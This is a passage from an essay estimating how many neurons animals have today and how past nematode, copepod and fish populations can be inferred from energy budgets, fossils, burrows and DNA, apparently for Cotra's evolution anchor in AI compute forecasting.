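| Mites and springtails | 9.5 × 10^18 | 2,500 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 4% |
| Krill | 10^15 | 10^6 (honey bee) | 10^21 | 0.2% |
| Humans | 8 × 10^9 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 7 × 10^20 | 0.1% |
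| Wild mammals | 3 × 10^11 | 4.9 × 10^8 (rabbit) | 1.5 × 10^20 | under 0.1% |
| Reptiles and amphibians | 6 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^7 (small lizard) | 7 × 10^19 | under 0.1% |
| Wild birds | 10^11 | 2.3 × 10^8 (great tit) | 2 × 10^19 | under 0.1% |
| Total | | | 6 × 10^23 | |

The neuron numbers for krill and the land vertebrates are Ray's, and the animals in brackets stand in for their groups. Humans have more neurons than all wild mammals and birds together, but only about a thousandth of the total. The long disagreement over the number of birds makes no real difference to the total. The table omits annelids and molluscs, which would together add 2 × 10^22 neurons at a guess of 10,000 per animal.

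Ray made a similar estimate for the AI researcher Paul Christiano and concluded that there are 10^23 to 10^24 neurons on Earth. In Ray's estimate, nematodes have 1.2 to 7.7 × 10^23, land arthropods 1 to 2 × 10^23 and fish 0.4 to 1.4 × 10^23. The total here, 6 × 10^23, is in the middle of Ray's range, though the animal groups make up different shares of it. Ray gave copepods only 1.6 × 10^21 neurons, because of the smaller count and the error in the larva's length.

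Ray's main text also gives a higher total, 1 to 3 × 10^24, which contradicts the summary. The difference seems to come from an upper figure of 2.73 × 10^24 for nematodes. Multiplying Ray's seabed count of 9.03 × 10^19 by 302 gives 2.73 × 10^22, which has the same digits, so the exponent in the upper figure is probably a misprint.

The estimate of fish neurons depends only weakly on the size of the fish. Ray divided the same 10 billion tonnes into bristlemouths and then into fish the size of commercial species. The number of individuals changed more than a hundredfold but the number of neurons only about threefold, because larger fish have more neurons each.

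### Is everything except nematodes a rounding error?

Alexander's answer in Astral Codex Ten was yes. (He also gave the size of the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is ten thousand times Cotra's figure.)

He is roughly right about the head count, since the other animals add somewhere between a few per cent and a quarter to the number of nematodes. But he is not right about neurons, because on the best guesses above, the other animals have about half as many as the nematodes. Including them would raise the total by a factor of 1.5, which is too much to call a rounding error but small for a forecast in orders of magnitude.

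The factor could be much larger, depending on how many copepods there are and how many neurons each has. If there are 1.4 × 10^20 copepods, as Milo Lab calculates, and each has 7,300 neurons, they have 10^24 neurons in total, more than twice as many as nematodes. If there are 1.6 × 10^19 and each has only the larva's 400 neurons, they have 6 × 10^21, and leaving them out would hardly change the total. Counting the neurons of a few common copepod species at several ages would narrow this range more than any new plankton survey.

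Counting neurons also assumes that every neuron performs the same amount of computation, but in Cotra's estimates a human neuron performs about 350 times as much as a nematode neuron. Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode is 33 FLOP/s per neuron, while the 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain is about 12,000 per neuron. This is why the total computation of seven billion people came so close to that of nematodes in Cotra's comparison, even though people have far fewer neurons in total.

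Cotra could set humans aside because they have been numerous for so short a time, but that argument does not work for fish. They have about 40 times as many neurons as humans do, and they have existed for hundreds of millions of years. If a fish neuron performed as much computation as a human one, the fish alive today would account for:

3 × 10^22 neurons × 12,000 FLOP/s ≈ 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP/s

That is almost 30 times the figure for nematodes. A fish neuron probably has fewer synapses than a human one, so the fish estimate is likely too high. But fish would still match the nematodes if each fish neuron performed only about 430 FLOP/s, a thirtieth of the human figure.

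## How can past numbers be inferred when these animals rarely fossilise?

The counts so far are all of living animals, and past populations can't be sampled in the same way. Nematodes have no shell or skeleton, so they seldom fossilise. The few known fossils, many of them in amber, show that nematodes existed but not how many lived in a square metre. Any estimate of past numbers therefore has to use other evidence, such as the food supply, body size, the remains of larger animals or the DNA of living animals.

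### Dividing the food supply by what one worm uses

Animals need carbon to build their bodies and to burn for energy. Nearly all of it comes from net primary production, the carbon that plants, algae and photosynthetic bacteria fix in a year minus what they respire. If a group of animals uses a known share of that production, the number alive is:

N = (net primary production × share the group uses) ÷ (carbon one animal uses in a year)

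The 2019 soil census contains the figures needed to calibrate this formula. Van den Hoogen and colleagues calculated the weight of nematodes from a database of their lengths and widths, then estimated how much carbon a worm of a given weight respires and how much it puts into growth. By their reckoning, the 4.4 × 10^20 worms in surface soils contain 31 million tonnes of carbon. In each month of the growing season they use 139 million tonnes, of which they respire 110 million. For one worm that is:

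1.39 × 10^14 g ÷ (4.4 × 10^20) ≈ 3.2 × 10^-7 g, or 0.32 micrograms of carbon a month

An average worm contains about 0.07 micrograms of carbon, so it uses more than four times its own body carbon every month.

The yearly figure depends on the length of the growing season. At six months, each worm uses 1.9 micrograms a year and all of them together use 0.83 billion tonnes. Land plants produce roughly 60 billion tonnes a year, so the worms' share is about 1.4%. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

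(6 × 10^16 g × 0.014) ÷ (1.9 × 10^-6 g) ≈ 4.4 × 10^20 worms

This doesn't test the formula, because the share came from the census. The calibration is useful because we then need to estimate only what has changed since a given period, not absolute numbers. If production halves and nothing else changes, the number of worms also halves, to 2.2 × 10^20.

Body size has a slightly weaker effect. In van den Hoogen and colleagues' method, respiration increases with the 0.75 power of body mass, and growth increases in proportion to mass. If every worm were twice as heavy, respiration would go up by a factor of 2^0.75, or 1.68, and growth by a factor of 2. The same number of worms would then use:

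110 × 1.68 + 29 × 2 ≈ 243 million tonnes a month

That is 1.75 times as much as now, so the same food would support 2.5 × 10^20 worms. A worm twice as long, with the same proportions, would be eight times as heavy, and the number would drop to about 8 × 10^19. For body size alone to lower the number tenfold, the average worm would have to be about 17 times as heavy, or 2.6 times as long.

The mix of species also affects the count. In the census figures, a fungus-eating nematode uses 0.12 micrograms of carbon a month and a predatory one uses 0.9, so a soil with more predators supports fewer nematodes on the same food.

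### The share is the weak input

Fossils don't show what share of plant growth nematodes used, and today that share varies greatly from place to place. The tropics have more than half of the plant growth on land but only a fifth of the soil nematodes, while boreal forests and tundra have roughly a twentieth of the growth and almost two-fifths of the nematodes. There are therefore about 20 times as many nematodes per tonne of plant growth in the far north as in the tropics.

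Temperature explains part of this. The metabolism of cold-blooded animals typically doubles with each 10°C of warming, so a worm at 5°C needs about a quarter as much food as one at 25°C. The census used a single respiration rate, for 15°C, so it probably overstates what northern worms consume. But a factor of about five remains unexplained by temperature, presumably because dead plant matter builds up in cold soils. Applying today's world share to a period without tundra could easily produce an estimate that is wrong by a factor of several.

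On the seabed, meiofauna seem to get a larger share of the food when food is scarce. In the published equation, their mass scales with food supply to the power of 0.44, so halving the food lowers their mass by only about a quarter. If their share were constant, their mass would fall by half.

Soil nematodes also depend on a larger share of plant growth than the 1.4% they use themselves. Most of them eat bacteria, fungi or other animals, which have already respired some of the carbon that plants fixed. If bacteria turn a third of their food into new cells, a worm that uses 1 g of bacterial carbon depends on 3 g of plant carbon.

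The worms' share is unknown but can't exceed 100%, which limits how many there could be. If worms of today's size used all 60 billion tonnes, there would be 3 × 10^22 of them, about 70 times the census figure. The real limit must be far lower, because bacteria and fungi do most of the decomposing. At the best guess for today's soils, 1.1 × 10^21 after correcting for worms that the laboratories missed, worms would use 3.5% of the total. At the high estimate of 3 × 10^21, they would use nearly 10%, or twice that if they feed all year. That seems a lot for one group of animals, which makes the high estimate somewhat less likely.

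### Twenty thousand tyrannosaurs

Body size is much easier to get from fossils than diet, at least for animals with bones. Among living species, large animals are usually sparser than small ones. In the 1980s the ecologist John Damuth compiled population densities and found that they fall roughly with the 0.75 power of body mass:

density = α × mass^-0.75

Here α is a constant that depends on the kind of animal. Marshall, Latorre and colleagues applied this rule to a dinosaur in *Absolute abundance and preservation rate of Tyrannosaurus rex* (2021). They put the average mass of a *T. rex* past its juvenile years at 5,200 kg, or 5.2 × 10^6 g. For α they used about 980, on the assumption that its metabolism was midway between those of flesh-eating mammals and large monitor lizards. The middle estimate for its range was 2.3 million km², and the species lasted for about 127,000 generations of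 19 years. The rest follows by multiplication:

980 × (5.2 × 10^6)^-0.75 ≈ 0.009 per km², or one per 110 km²

0.009 per km² × 2.3 million km² ≈ 20,000 alive at any one time

20,000 × 127,000 generations ≈ 2.5 billion that ever lived

The 95% range is 1,300 to 328,000 for the number alive and 140 million to 42 billion for the total. Most of the uncertainty comes from α, which could be about 15 times higher or lower. Living carnivores of the same size can have very different population densities. In Inverse's *How many T. rexes ever lived?*, Marshall says spotted hyenas live at 50 times the density of jaguars.

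Meiri (2022), in *Population sizes of Tyrannosaurus rex cannot be precisely estimated*, argued that even this range is too narrow. Population density varies by a factor of 17 among surveys of jaguars and 5,220 among surveys of spotted hyenas. Meiri also analysed 10,031 populations of land vertebrates and found that the size of the surveyed area explained 64.7% of the variation in density, and that adding body mass raised this only to 64.8%. Surveys of large areas take in more unsuitable ground, which lowers the average density. The effects of area and body mass are hard to separate because ecologists tend to survey large animals over large areas, but the finding casts doubt on the rule linking density to body mass, on which the whole calculation depends.

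Marshall, Latorre and Wilson (2022) replied in *With what precision can the population size of Tyrannosaurus rex be estimated?* that they needed only a long-term average. A population that rises and falls with seasons, droughts and changes in geographic range still has an average, which can be estimated without knowing the population's history. This answers the objection about fluctuations well, and it applies equally to worms. They did not resolve the objection about survey areas, but said they would welcome an assessment of the densities they had used. They also conceded that their stated ranges were probably too narrow, though not badly so.

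Griebeler (2023), in *Vital statistics, absolute abundance and preservation rate of Tyrannosaurus rex*, revised a different part of the model. Marshall and colleagues had started from a survival curve and calculated that each adult must have had about one young every five years to keep the population steady, which is very few for an egg-laying animal. Griebeler started from the number of eggs that a bird or reptile of that size would lay, 53 or 209 a year, and calculated survival from that. This gave a total of 1.7 billion *T. rex* that ever lived, with a range of 0.7 to 2.4 billion across five sets of assumptions.

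The lowest of these totals looks like an artefact because it depends on a generation time of 61 years. Generation time is supposed to be the average age of parents, but no *T. rex* in the model lives past 28.

Griebeler's revision lowered the standing population only slightly, from 20,000 to about 19,200. Births, deaths and generation times mostly affect the number that ever lived, but Cotra's formula uses the number alive at one moment.

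### Scaling down to a worm

Buffalo (2021), in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, used the same approach for 172 living animal species, multiplying each species' density, predicted from body size, by the area of its range. To check the results, Buffalo compared the mass implied by each phylum's numbers with Bar-On and colleagues' totals. The implied mass of *C. elegans*, the only nematode included, was five times what an average nematode species should have. That is close for such a rough method, but the comparison covers only one of about 25,000 nematode species.

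Body-size scaling gives the density of one species, so counting all nematodes also requires the number of species living side by side, which nobody knows for fossil soils. The choice of α matters even more for worms than for dinosaurs. An average soil nematode weighs about 0.7 micrograms, some 13 orders of magnitude less than a *T. rex*. With the *T. rex* value of α, the rule predicts 41 worms of each species per square metre. Surface soils average 3.4 million worms per square metre, so more than 80,000 species would have to live side by side, which is far too many to be plausible. Invertebrates therefore need their own α, but the only way to find it is to count living invertebrates.

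The rule also implies that species of all sizes use about the same amount of energy per square kilometre, if density falls with the 0.75 power of mass while each animal's energy use increases with the same power. Buffalo likewise attributes the pattern to energy budgets. Using the rule therefore replaces the unknown share of production with an assumption that all species get equal shares.

### Shells in limestone

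Marine animals with shells have left a much better record. Pulkit Singh, Jonathan Payne and colleagues compiled data on 7,749 limestone samples from the past 541 million years for *Macroevolutionary coupling of marine biomass and biodiversity across the Phanerozoic* (2025). They used the share of each rock that consists of shells and skeletons as a measure of how much life there was. Geologists measure that share by examining see-through slices of the rock under a microscope, as a photograph in Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, shows.

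The share of shell in the sediment broadly followed the number of kinds of animals, rising over the long term and falling sharply at mass extinctions. Stanford University (2025) described this as a general increase in the total mass of marine organisms. *540 million years of ocean life measured in landmark global study* (The Brighter Side of News) reports that the share was 3% after the extinction at the end of the Permian and has been over 40% in the Cenozoic. If the rest of the sediment had built up at a constant rate, shell would have built up about 20 times as fast in the Cenozoic as after that extinction.

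But the rate need not have been constant. A seabed that receives little mud can form shell-rich rock from a modest number of animals. The samples also include the shells of algae and single-celled organisms, and a thick-shelled clam adds more to the rock than a thin-shelled one with the same amount of flesh. The pattern was consistent across water depths, latitudes and geological settings, so a purely local explanation is unlikely. The pattern is good evidence that shelled organisms became more abundant, but weaker evidence for the size of the increase.

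Susan Kidwell and Patrick Brenchley had reported a related trend in the 1990s. Shell beds, layers packed with shells, are mostly thin in Ordovician and Silurian rocks and often much thicker in rocks from the last 23 million years. Tougher shells would thicken the beds just as more shells would, because they last longer before they dissolve or break up.

None of this measures animals without shells. An increase in clams could mean that there was more food for everything on the seabed, including worms, or just that clams took a larger share of the food.

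### Bigger appetites

Palaeontologists can use the size of an extinct snail's shell, the temperature of the water and the metabolism of the snail's living relatives to estimate how much energy it used. *The influence of the biological pump on ocean chemistry* cites studies of snails, clams and brachiopods (shelled animals that resemble clams) that suggest animal metabolism increased more than tenfold over the Phanerozoic. Richard Bambach and others took this to mean that the sea had come to produce more food. The paper uses simulations of ocean chemistry to question that interpretation, and argues that changes in where the sea lacked oxygen may also have contributed.

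Higher metabolism alone does not show whether animals became more numerous, because the food a group needs is the number of animals multiplied by what each one uses. If each animal used ten times as much food, a tenfold larger supply would support the same number of animals, and an unchanged supply would support a tenth as many.

Size trends also differ between related groups. *Cephalopod body size and macroecology through deep time* compiled the largest known specimens of four groups of cephalopods, the class that includes squid and nautiluses, for each stage since the late Cambrian. Ammonoids and the relatives of squid tended to get larger over time, nautilids got larger slowly, and the straight-shelled orthocones got smaller for most of their history. If close relatives can change in opposite directions, the size of clams is a poor guide to the size of worms.

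Using these trends in an energy budget could easily lead to circular reasoning. *A bottom-up perspective on ecosystem change in Mesozoic oceans* notes that some of the best arguments for rising production in ancient seas come from the animal record that the production is supposed to explain. Inferring more food from more animals, and then more animals from more food, adds no new information. An estimate for worms would be less circular because it would use the record of one group to predict another, but evidence about production that does not depend on animals is better.

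Even if the sea's food supply grew tenfold, the seabed equation implies that the mass of meiofauna less than tripled, so a large change in the shell record may correspond to a modest change in nematodes.

### Burrows and bitten leaves

Animals that dig through the seabed destroy its fine layers of sediment. Geologists grade the damage on a scale from intact layers to fully mixed mud, which indicates roughly how active the burrowers were and how deep they went. Distinctive burrows also show where particular animals lived. *Zoophycos macroevolution since 541 Ma* follows one such burrow from shallow seas to the continental slope. Its makers began moving into deeper water three times, in the late Silurian, the late Devonian and the Middle Triassic, and left the shallows completely in the Cenozoic. The study attributes the moves to competition in shallow water and a growing supply of food on the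 seabed.

Fossil burrows are a poor measure of how many animals lived in the seabed. Once a layer is fully mixed, further digging leaves no trace, and a few animals can mix mud that builds up slowly as thoroughly as many animals can mix mud that builds up fast. Nematodes mostly squeeze between the grains and rarely leave visible traces. But a burrowed seabed shows there was enough oxygen and food for larger animals, which usually means there was enough for nematodes too. An undisturbed seabed is harder to interpret, because many nematodes can live with less oxygen than clams or large worms need.

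On land, the closest equivalent is insect damage on fossil leaves. Palaeobotanists collect several hundred leaves from one layer and record how many have holes, chewed edges, galls, or the tunnels of larvae that fed inside the leaf. The share of damaged leaves understates differences between sites, because a second bite on the same leaf does not add to it. If bites fall at random with an average of m per leaf, the share is:

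share damaged = 1 − e^-m

A site with 30% damaged leaves has an average of 0.36 bites per leaf, and one with 60% has 0.92, so twice the share of damaged leaves here means about 2.6 times as many bites. The second site did not necessarily have 2.6 times as many insects, because a leaf that stays on the tree for two years collects twice the damage of one that falls after a year. Each insect can also eat more when the weather is warm or the leaves are tender.

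Damage on fossil leaves can show that plant-eating insects had arrived and whether they were doing well, but most land arthropods don't eat living leaves. More than nine-tenths are soil mites and springtails, many of which eat fungi or dead plants. Root-feeding nematodes also leave no marks on leaves.

### Why DNA gives numbers that are far too low

Living animals carry some information about past numbers in their DNA. Two copies of the same stretch of DNA, taken from different members of a species, differ at a small fraction of positions. Mutation adds such differences and chance removes them, faster in small populations than in large ones. For mutations that neither help nor harm the animal, the expected fraction is roughly:

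π ≈ 4Nμ

Here π is the genetic diversity, N the population size and μ the mutation rate per position per generation, which is between 10^-9 and 10^-8 in animals. Solving for N gives N = π ÷ (4μ). This is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would have the observed diversity.

The fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* shows how far this can be from the number alive. *Previously unmeasured genetic diversity explains part of Lewontin's paradox* puts its population at more than 10^14 and its diversity at about 0.01. The effective population size is then:

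0.01 ÷ (4 × 10^-8) to 0.01 ÷ (4 × 10^-9) = 250,000 to 2.5 million

There are at least 40 million times as many flies as that. The mismatch is called Lewontin's paradox, after the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who described it in 1974. Among the 172 species in Buffalo's study, population sizes span 12 orders of magnitude but diversity only three. Buffalo estimates that diversity rises 13% for each tenfold increase in population, so a 13% error in measuring diversity would change the inferred number of animals by a factor of ten.

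Buffalo tested whether natural selection could explain the paradox. When a useful mutation spreads through a species, the DNA next to it spreads too and replaces other variants, and this happens more often in large populations. Buffalo modelled this effect at the strength measured in another fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, where it is unusually strong, and then with selection ten times stronger. Neither version fitted the data. Buffalo concluded that past population crashes and recoveries are a more likely cause, but the paradox remains unsolved.

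Crashes have such a large effect because the long-term effective size is close to a harmonic mean, which small values dominate. If a population of 10^9 drops to 10^4 in one generation out of every hundred, its average size is 9.9 × 10^8, but its effective size is only about 10^6. Booms have little effect on effective size. In the crown-of-thorns starfish, which eats coral and sometimes multiplies enormously, *High germline mutation rates, but not extreme population outbreaks, influence genetic diversity* found no effect of the outbreaks on diversity. The evolution anchor requires the ordinary average, not the harmonic mean.

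DNA also can't be used to estimate population sizes far enough back. Two copies of a gene in a population typically trace back to a common ancestor about 2N generations ago, where N is the effective population size. With an effective size of a million and ten generations a year, that is 200,000 years, less than 0.05% of the time since the Cambrian began.

### How tight a bound the energy budget gives

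Only the energy budget can give a total for all nematodes in a past period without a count of their species. Suppose that for some period with plants on land, the estimate of production is good to within a factor of 3, the estimate of the worms' share to within a factor of 3, and the carbon that one worm uses to within a factor of 2. These are judgements, and the error in the share could be larger for a world with very different vegetation. If the errors are independent, they combine as:

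e^√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 5.5

The estimated number of soil nematodes relative to today would then be accurate to within a factor of about five or six either way. Including a threefold uncertainty in today's number widens this to a factor of between seven and eight. At worst, if the first three errors were all in the same direction, the estimate relative to today would be off by a factor of 18.

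That is far from precise, but even for *T. rex*, a single species with good fossils, the 95% range spans a factor of 250. The seabed estimate depends less on production, because a threefold error in the food supply changes the mass of meiofauna only 1.6-fold. Averaging over many periods would also reduce errors that vary between periods, but it would not reduce an error in the share if that error applied to every period.

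The calculation for soil assumes that plants grew on land and that nematodes already lived in the soil beneath them. For the early Paleozoic, when plants reached land and when nematodes reached the soil matter more than any of the factors above.

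## When did small animals fill the seabed, the water and the land?

For roughly the first quarter of the Phanerozoic, nearly all nematodes must have lived under water, because the land had hardly any soil. By the best guesses, the seabed today holds only about an eighth of all nematodes. The average number alive over time therefore depends on when each habitat filled up.

The oldest fossil of a group gives its minimum age, while a molecular clock estimates when its lineage began. With this method, researchers count the differences between the DNA or proteins of living species, use fossils of known age to estimate how fast these differences build up, and calculate how long ago the species shared an ancestor. But the evolution anchor requires the date when the animals became abundant, which may be much later than either of these dates.

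*Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) explains that fossils always give a later date than the true origin, because two lineages separate genetically before their bodies look different, and those differences then have to fossilise. A weakness of molecular clocks is that each fossil used to set the rate needs an assumed maximum age as well as a minimum. Earlier clock studies allowed very old maximum ages and put the first animals more than 635 million years ago. Using revised dates for several important fossil beds, Carlisle and colleagues estimate 599 to 590 million years for the first animals, and 587 to 580 million for the ancestor shared by jellyfish, worms and vertebrates. Nearly all animals with neurons descend from that ancestor, so these estimates support Cotra's starting date of about 600 million years ago.

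### The first worms in the seabed

Nematodes, arthropods and several smaller groups of worms belong to the Ecdysozoa, the animals that moult their outer covering as they grow. The oldest known member is *Uncus dzaugisi*, a worm-like animal that rarely grew longer than a few centimetres. *Tiny worm makes for big evolutionary discovery* (Nightingale, 2024) describes it as the only member from before the Cambrian. It comes from South Australian rocks that *Tiny ancient worm sheds big light on evolution mystery* (Harvard University) dates to 555 million years ago. Before that discovery, the oldest clear body fossils of the group were 536 to 532 million years old, according to *Musculature of an Early Cambrian cycloneuralian animal*.

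*Uncus* shows that the wider group existed, but nobody has found an early fossil from the nematodes' own branch, so its age can only be estimated with molecular clocks. Qing, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Phylogenomic Insights into the Evolution and Origin of Nematoda*, compared the genomes of 156 nematodes, 60 of them newly sequenced. They estimate that nematodes split from their closest relatives, the hairworms, 531 million years ago, with a range of 620 to 455 million. Carlisle and colleagues date the origin of the whole Ecdysozoa to between 574 and 553 million years ago. If they are right, nematodes cannot have split off as early as the oldest part of that range.

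The common ancestors of the three main branches of living nematodes each lived between 482 and 446 million years ago, but these dates have large errors. Most nematode fossils come from amber and are too young to help date these ancestors. Qing and colleagues put the split between two parasites of humans, *Trichinella* and the whipworm *Trichuris*, at 202 million years ago, whereas two earlier studies put it at 275 and 281 million.

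Burrows are a better guide to when small worms became common. Networks of burrows made by meiofauna are rare in Brazilian rocks from the very end of the Ediacaran, the period before the Cambrian, but burrows of this size are common in early Cambrian rocks. Nobody can tell which of them nematodes made, but animals of about nematode size were living in shallow seabeds in large numbers by around 520 million years ago, so nematodes could probably have done the same.

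### Why the mud stayed layered for so long

Larger burrowers took much longer to change the seabed. Today they churn its upper layer, nearly 10 cm thick on average, into a uniform mud. Tarhan, Droser and colleagues found no major mixing until the late Silurian, at least 120 million years after the burst of new animal groups in the early Cambrian, even though burrowing animals had moved into the mud very early (*Protracted Development of Bioturbation through the Early Palaeozoic Era*, 2015; reported in World Economic Forum, *Why ancient marine animals were slow to stir up the seabed*, 2015). Geologists had long assumed that the mixing began with that burst.

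A decade later, Tarhan, Pippenger and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking bioturbation through time*, extended the record to the present. Geologists can grade how far burrowers have destroyed the layers in a rock, and can also measure the thickness of the sand layers that storms spread over mud. Modern burrowers mix the thinnest sand layers into the mud, so thin layers survive only where there was little mixing. In one set of early Cambrian rocks, the surviving layers average just 1.3 cm. Such evidence suggests that the mixed layer in shallow, muddy seas was about 0.2 cm deep in the early Cambrian and 1.5 cm in the late Silurian. Mixing was still patchy in the Early Devonian. In Algeria, 86% of a 430 m stack of rock from that time has no sign of burrowing. By the Cretaceous, animals were thoroughly mixing the sediment on most of the shelf.

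Some individual burrows went deep much earlier. The deepest burrows at each site have a median depth of 7.6 cm in the early Paleozoic and 30 cm in the Cenozoic. These depths are not corrected for later compression by the overlying rock.

It is hard to say how much a thin mixed layer limited nematodes. Removing the lower 4 cm from the top 5 cm of today's seabed would take away less than four-fifths of the nematodes there, because they are densest near the surface. Fewer large animals also meant less competition for food. Half of today's number seems a reasonable guess for the early Paleozoic seabed.

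### When animals settled the deep sea floor

More than half of today's seabed meiofauna live below 3,000 m, so before there was life in the soil, an empty deep sea would have greatly reduced the total number of small animals. In *Early colonization of the deep-sea bottom*, Buatois, Mángano and colleagues (2025) compiled traces of animal activity from 720 rock units of Ediacaran to Devonian age. They included deposits with no traces, so they could distinguish an empty seabed from an unstudied one.

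*The ichnologic signature of deep-sea colonization during the Ordovician radiation* (Buatois, Mángano and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the same project, describes the stages of deep-sea colonization. Ediacaran animals left simple trails as they grazed on mats of microbes. In the Cambrian, some fed under the mats in more complicated patterns. Around the beginning of the Ordovician, animals started building permanent open burrows, apparently to trap food or grow bacteria. One example, a hexagonal mesh of tunnels called *Paleodictyon*, first appeared in shallow water in the early Cambrian and moved to the deep sea in the early Ordovician, according to *Abundance and morphology of Paleodictyon nodosum, observed at the Clarion-Clipperton Zone*. Similar burrows exist today on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, about 3,500 m down.

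By the Late Ordovician or early Silurian, roughly 445 million years ago, the deep-sea community looked fairly modern. The University of Portsmouth (2025) says the process took around 100 million years. Rising oxygen may have determined how quickly it happened.

These rocks are a biased sample of the deep sea. Old ocean floor sinks into the mantle with its sediment, so very little from before the Cretaceous survives. Many of the early Paleozoic deposits formed on continental slopes or at their foot, and animals could have filled the abyssal plains later. In Tarhan and colleagues' data, burrows in deeper water reached near-modern depths only in the Cretaceous. Without animals below 3,000 m, today's seabed total would drop by 55 to 65%. But many nematodes need less food and oxygen than the animals that build large burrows, so they may well have reached the deep seabed before those animals did.

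Researchers still disagree about how long the ancestors of today's deep-sea animals have lived there. *Ancient Origin of the Modern Deep-Sea Fauna* notes that most estimates place their arrival in the latest Mesozoic or the Cenozoic. *Explaining bathymetric diversity patterns in marine benthic invertebrates and demersal fishes* describes some researchers' view that lack of oxygen emptied the deep sea several times and that animals from shallower water then resettled it. The length of these empty intervals affects the average number of animals alive at any one time, but how often the species changed does not.

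### Copepods, plankton feeders and fish

Copepods have a fairly tough outer skeleton but a very poor fossil record. *Early Miocene amber inclusions from Mexico reveal antiquity of mangrove-associated copepods* reports body fossils from only three of the eight living orders. Fragments from Oman, about 303 million years old, are among the oldest.

Fossils of copepod-like mouthparts are much older. Harvey, Vélez and Butterfield (2012), in *Exceptionally preserved crustaceans from western Canada reveal a cryptic Cambrian radiation*, found flattened pieces of crustacean limbs and jaws in middle and late Cambrian mudstones, including copepod-like mandibles (biting or grinding jaws). Harvey and Pedder (2013), in *Copepod Mandible Palynomorphs from the Nolichucky Shale (Cambrian, Tennessee)*, identified more from a second site. Copepods or their close relatives therefore existed about 500 million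 years ago, almost 200 million years before the Omani fragments. With a gap that long, we can't infer how many there were from the lack of fossils.

A jaw also does not show whether the animal drifted or lived on the seabed. The Canadian mudstones formed in a shallow sea, and many living copepods crawl on the bottom. But some Cambrian crustaceans did feed on particles suspended in the water. *Evolutionary escalation in an exceptionally preserved Cambrian biota from the Grand Canyon* describes examples 507 to 502 million years old.

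The best early evidence for small animals in the open ocean comes from graptolites, colonial animals that drifted and filtered food from the water. Their skeletons are abundant in shales from the Ordovician onwards. Plankton that fed so many graptolites could probably have fed small crustaceans too. So 480 million years ago is a reasonable date for a well-populated ocean surface, but not for copepods as numerous as today's, because some other animal, with more neurons or fewer, may have eaten most of the food.

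The oldest fish-like fossils, from Chengjiang in southern China, are about 518 million years old. Carlisle and colleagues' molecular clock dates the last common ancestor of living vertebrates to about 507 million years ago. Both dates can be right, because the fossils may belong to branches that split off earlier and died out. Fish remained a minor group for the next hundred million years and became common and varied in the Devonian.

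Lanternfish and bristlemouths, which make up most of the fish alive now, belong to groups with no known fossils older than the Cretaceous. Other fish may have lived in the ocean's middle depths before them, but the fossil record there is very thin. The timing matters because fish could contribute more than nematodes to the evolution anchor if each fish neuron performs enough computation. Fish have been common for about three-quarters of the Phanerozoic, but large populations in the open ocean's middle depths have existed for less than a fifth of it if they began only 100 million years ago.

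### Life on land before soil

Habitats of some kind have existed on land for at least a billion years, according to *A molecular palaeobiological exploration of arthropod terrestrialization*. For most of that time they were thin crusts of microbes on damp ground. Nematodes live in such crusts in deserts today, so land without plants could have supported some small animals.

Modern deserts give a rough upper limit. Hot deserts in the 2020 soil database average 193 nematodes per 100 g of dry soil. If all ice-free land were like that, the same conversion as before gives:

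1,930 per kg × 1,200 kg/m³ × 0.15 m × 1.3 × 10^14 m² ≈ 4.5 × 10^19 nematodes

That is a tenth of the census total for surface soils. It is probably too high for a world without plants, since most of the sampled deserts have at least some shrubs or grass. Using the desert median of 44 instead gives 10^19, or about 2% of the census total.

Spores from the first land plants appear in rocks about 470 million years old, and fossil stems in rocks about 430 million years old. The plants were small and probably grew mostly on wet ground. *Was There a Cambrian Explosion on Land?* (Tihelka, Howard and colleagues, 2022) reports that complex communities of land plants and animals appear in the fossil record in the Silurian and Devonian, but that recent molecular clocks and some new fossil evidence point to a much earlier start.

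Molecular clock studies give different dates for when arachnids, the group that includes mites, came ashore. *A molecular palaeobiological exploration* concludes that the ancestors of insects and springtails came ashore in the Ordovician, and arachnids in the Ordovician or Silurian. Lozano-Fernandez, Tanner and colleagues (2020), in *A Cambrian–Ordovician Terrestrialization of Arachnids*, prefer an earlier date for arachnids. But they found that arachnids diversified fastest between the Permian and the Early Cretaceous, at least 150 million years later. A few lineages can live on a shoreline for a long time without becoming numerous, so I would give these early dates little weight in a count of individuals.

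### The Rhynie chert

About 407 million years ago, hot springs in what is now Aberdeenshire, Scotland, flooded a marsh with silica-rich water. The silica hardened around the plants and small animals and preserved them in fine detail. The resulting rock, the Rhynie chert, contains the oldest known springtail (*Rhyniella praecursor*) and the oldest widely accepted mites.

The chert also contains *Palaeonema phyticum*, the oldest fossil that is certainly a nematode. *Signatures of adaptation to plant parasitism in nematode genomes* gives its age as about 396 million years, but this is an older estimate, and the chert is now usually dated to 407 million years. The worms lay in the small air chambers behind the pores of the plant *Aglaophyton major*, so they may have been parasites rather than soil animals.

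Nematodes, mites and springtails, the three groups that dominate soil today, are unlikely to have all arrived just as the springs flooded the marsh. More likely, their fossils there are the oldest because no earlier deposit preserved such small land animals so well. We can't estimate a world density from one marsh, but its fossils show that the main animals of a modern soil already lived together. *Evolution of Animal Parasitism in Nematodes of the Suborder Spirurina* also places nematodes in soil beside arthropods by the early Devonian, and suggests that the order Rhabditida may have come ashore as early as the Cambrian.

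That earlier date is hard to confirm. The order Rhabditida includes *C. elegans* and many of the bacteria-eating nematodes common in soil. Qing and colleagues date the common ancestors of its three suborders to 361, 336 and 323 million years ago. The order must be older, but much of its surviving variety arose after plants had spread over the land.

### Forests and deeper soils

Most Rhynie plants stood less than half a metre tall and lacked the extensive roots of trees. The oldest known fossil forests are about 390 million years old. By about 385 million years ago, trees in what is now New York State had roots that spread for several metres, and by the end of the Devonian, forests grew on several continents. Roots broke up rock, held sediment in place and left dead matter below the surface. Fallen leaves and wood fed fungi and bacteria, which fed mites, springtails and worms.

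Soils can hold many small animals without trees, as tundra soils do today. The soil count therefore starts with the Rhynie chert, although it could start with the forests instead. Organic matter could build up under low plants wherever the ground stayed wet, but nobody knows how much of the Early Devonian land had such plant cover.

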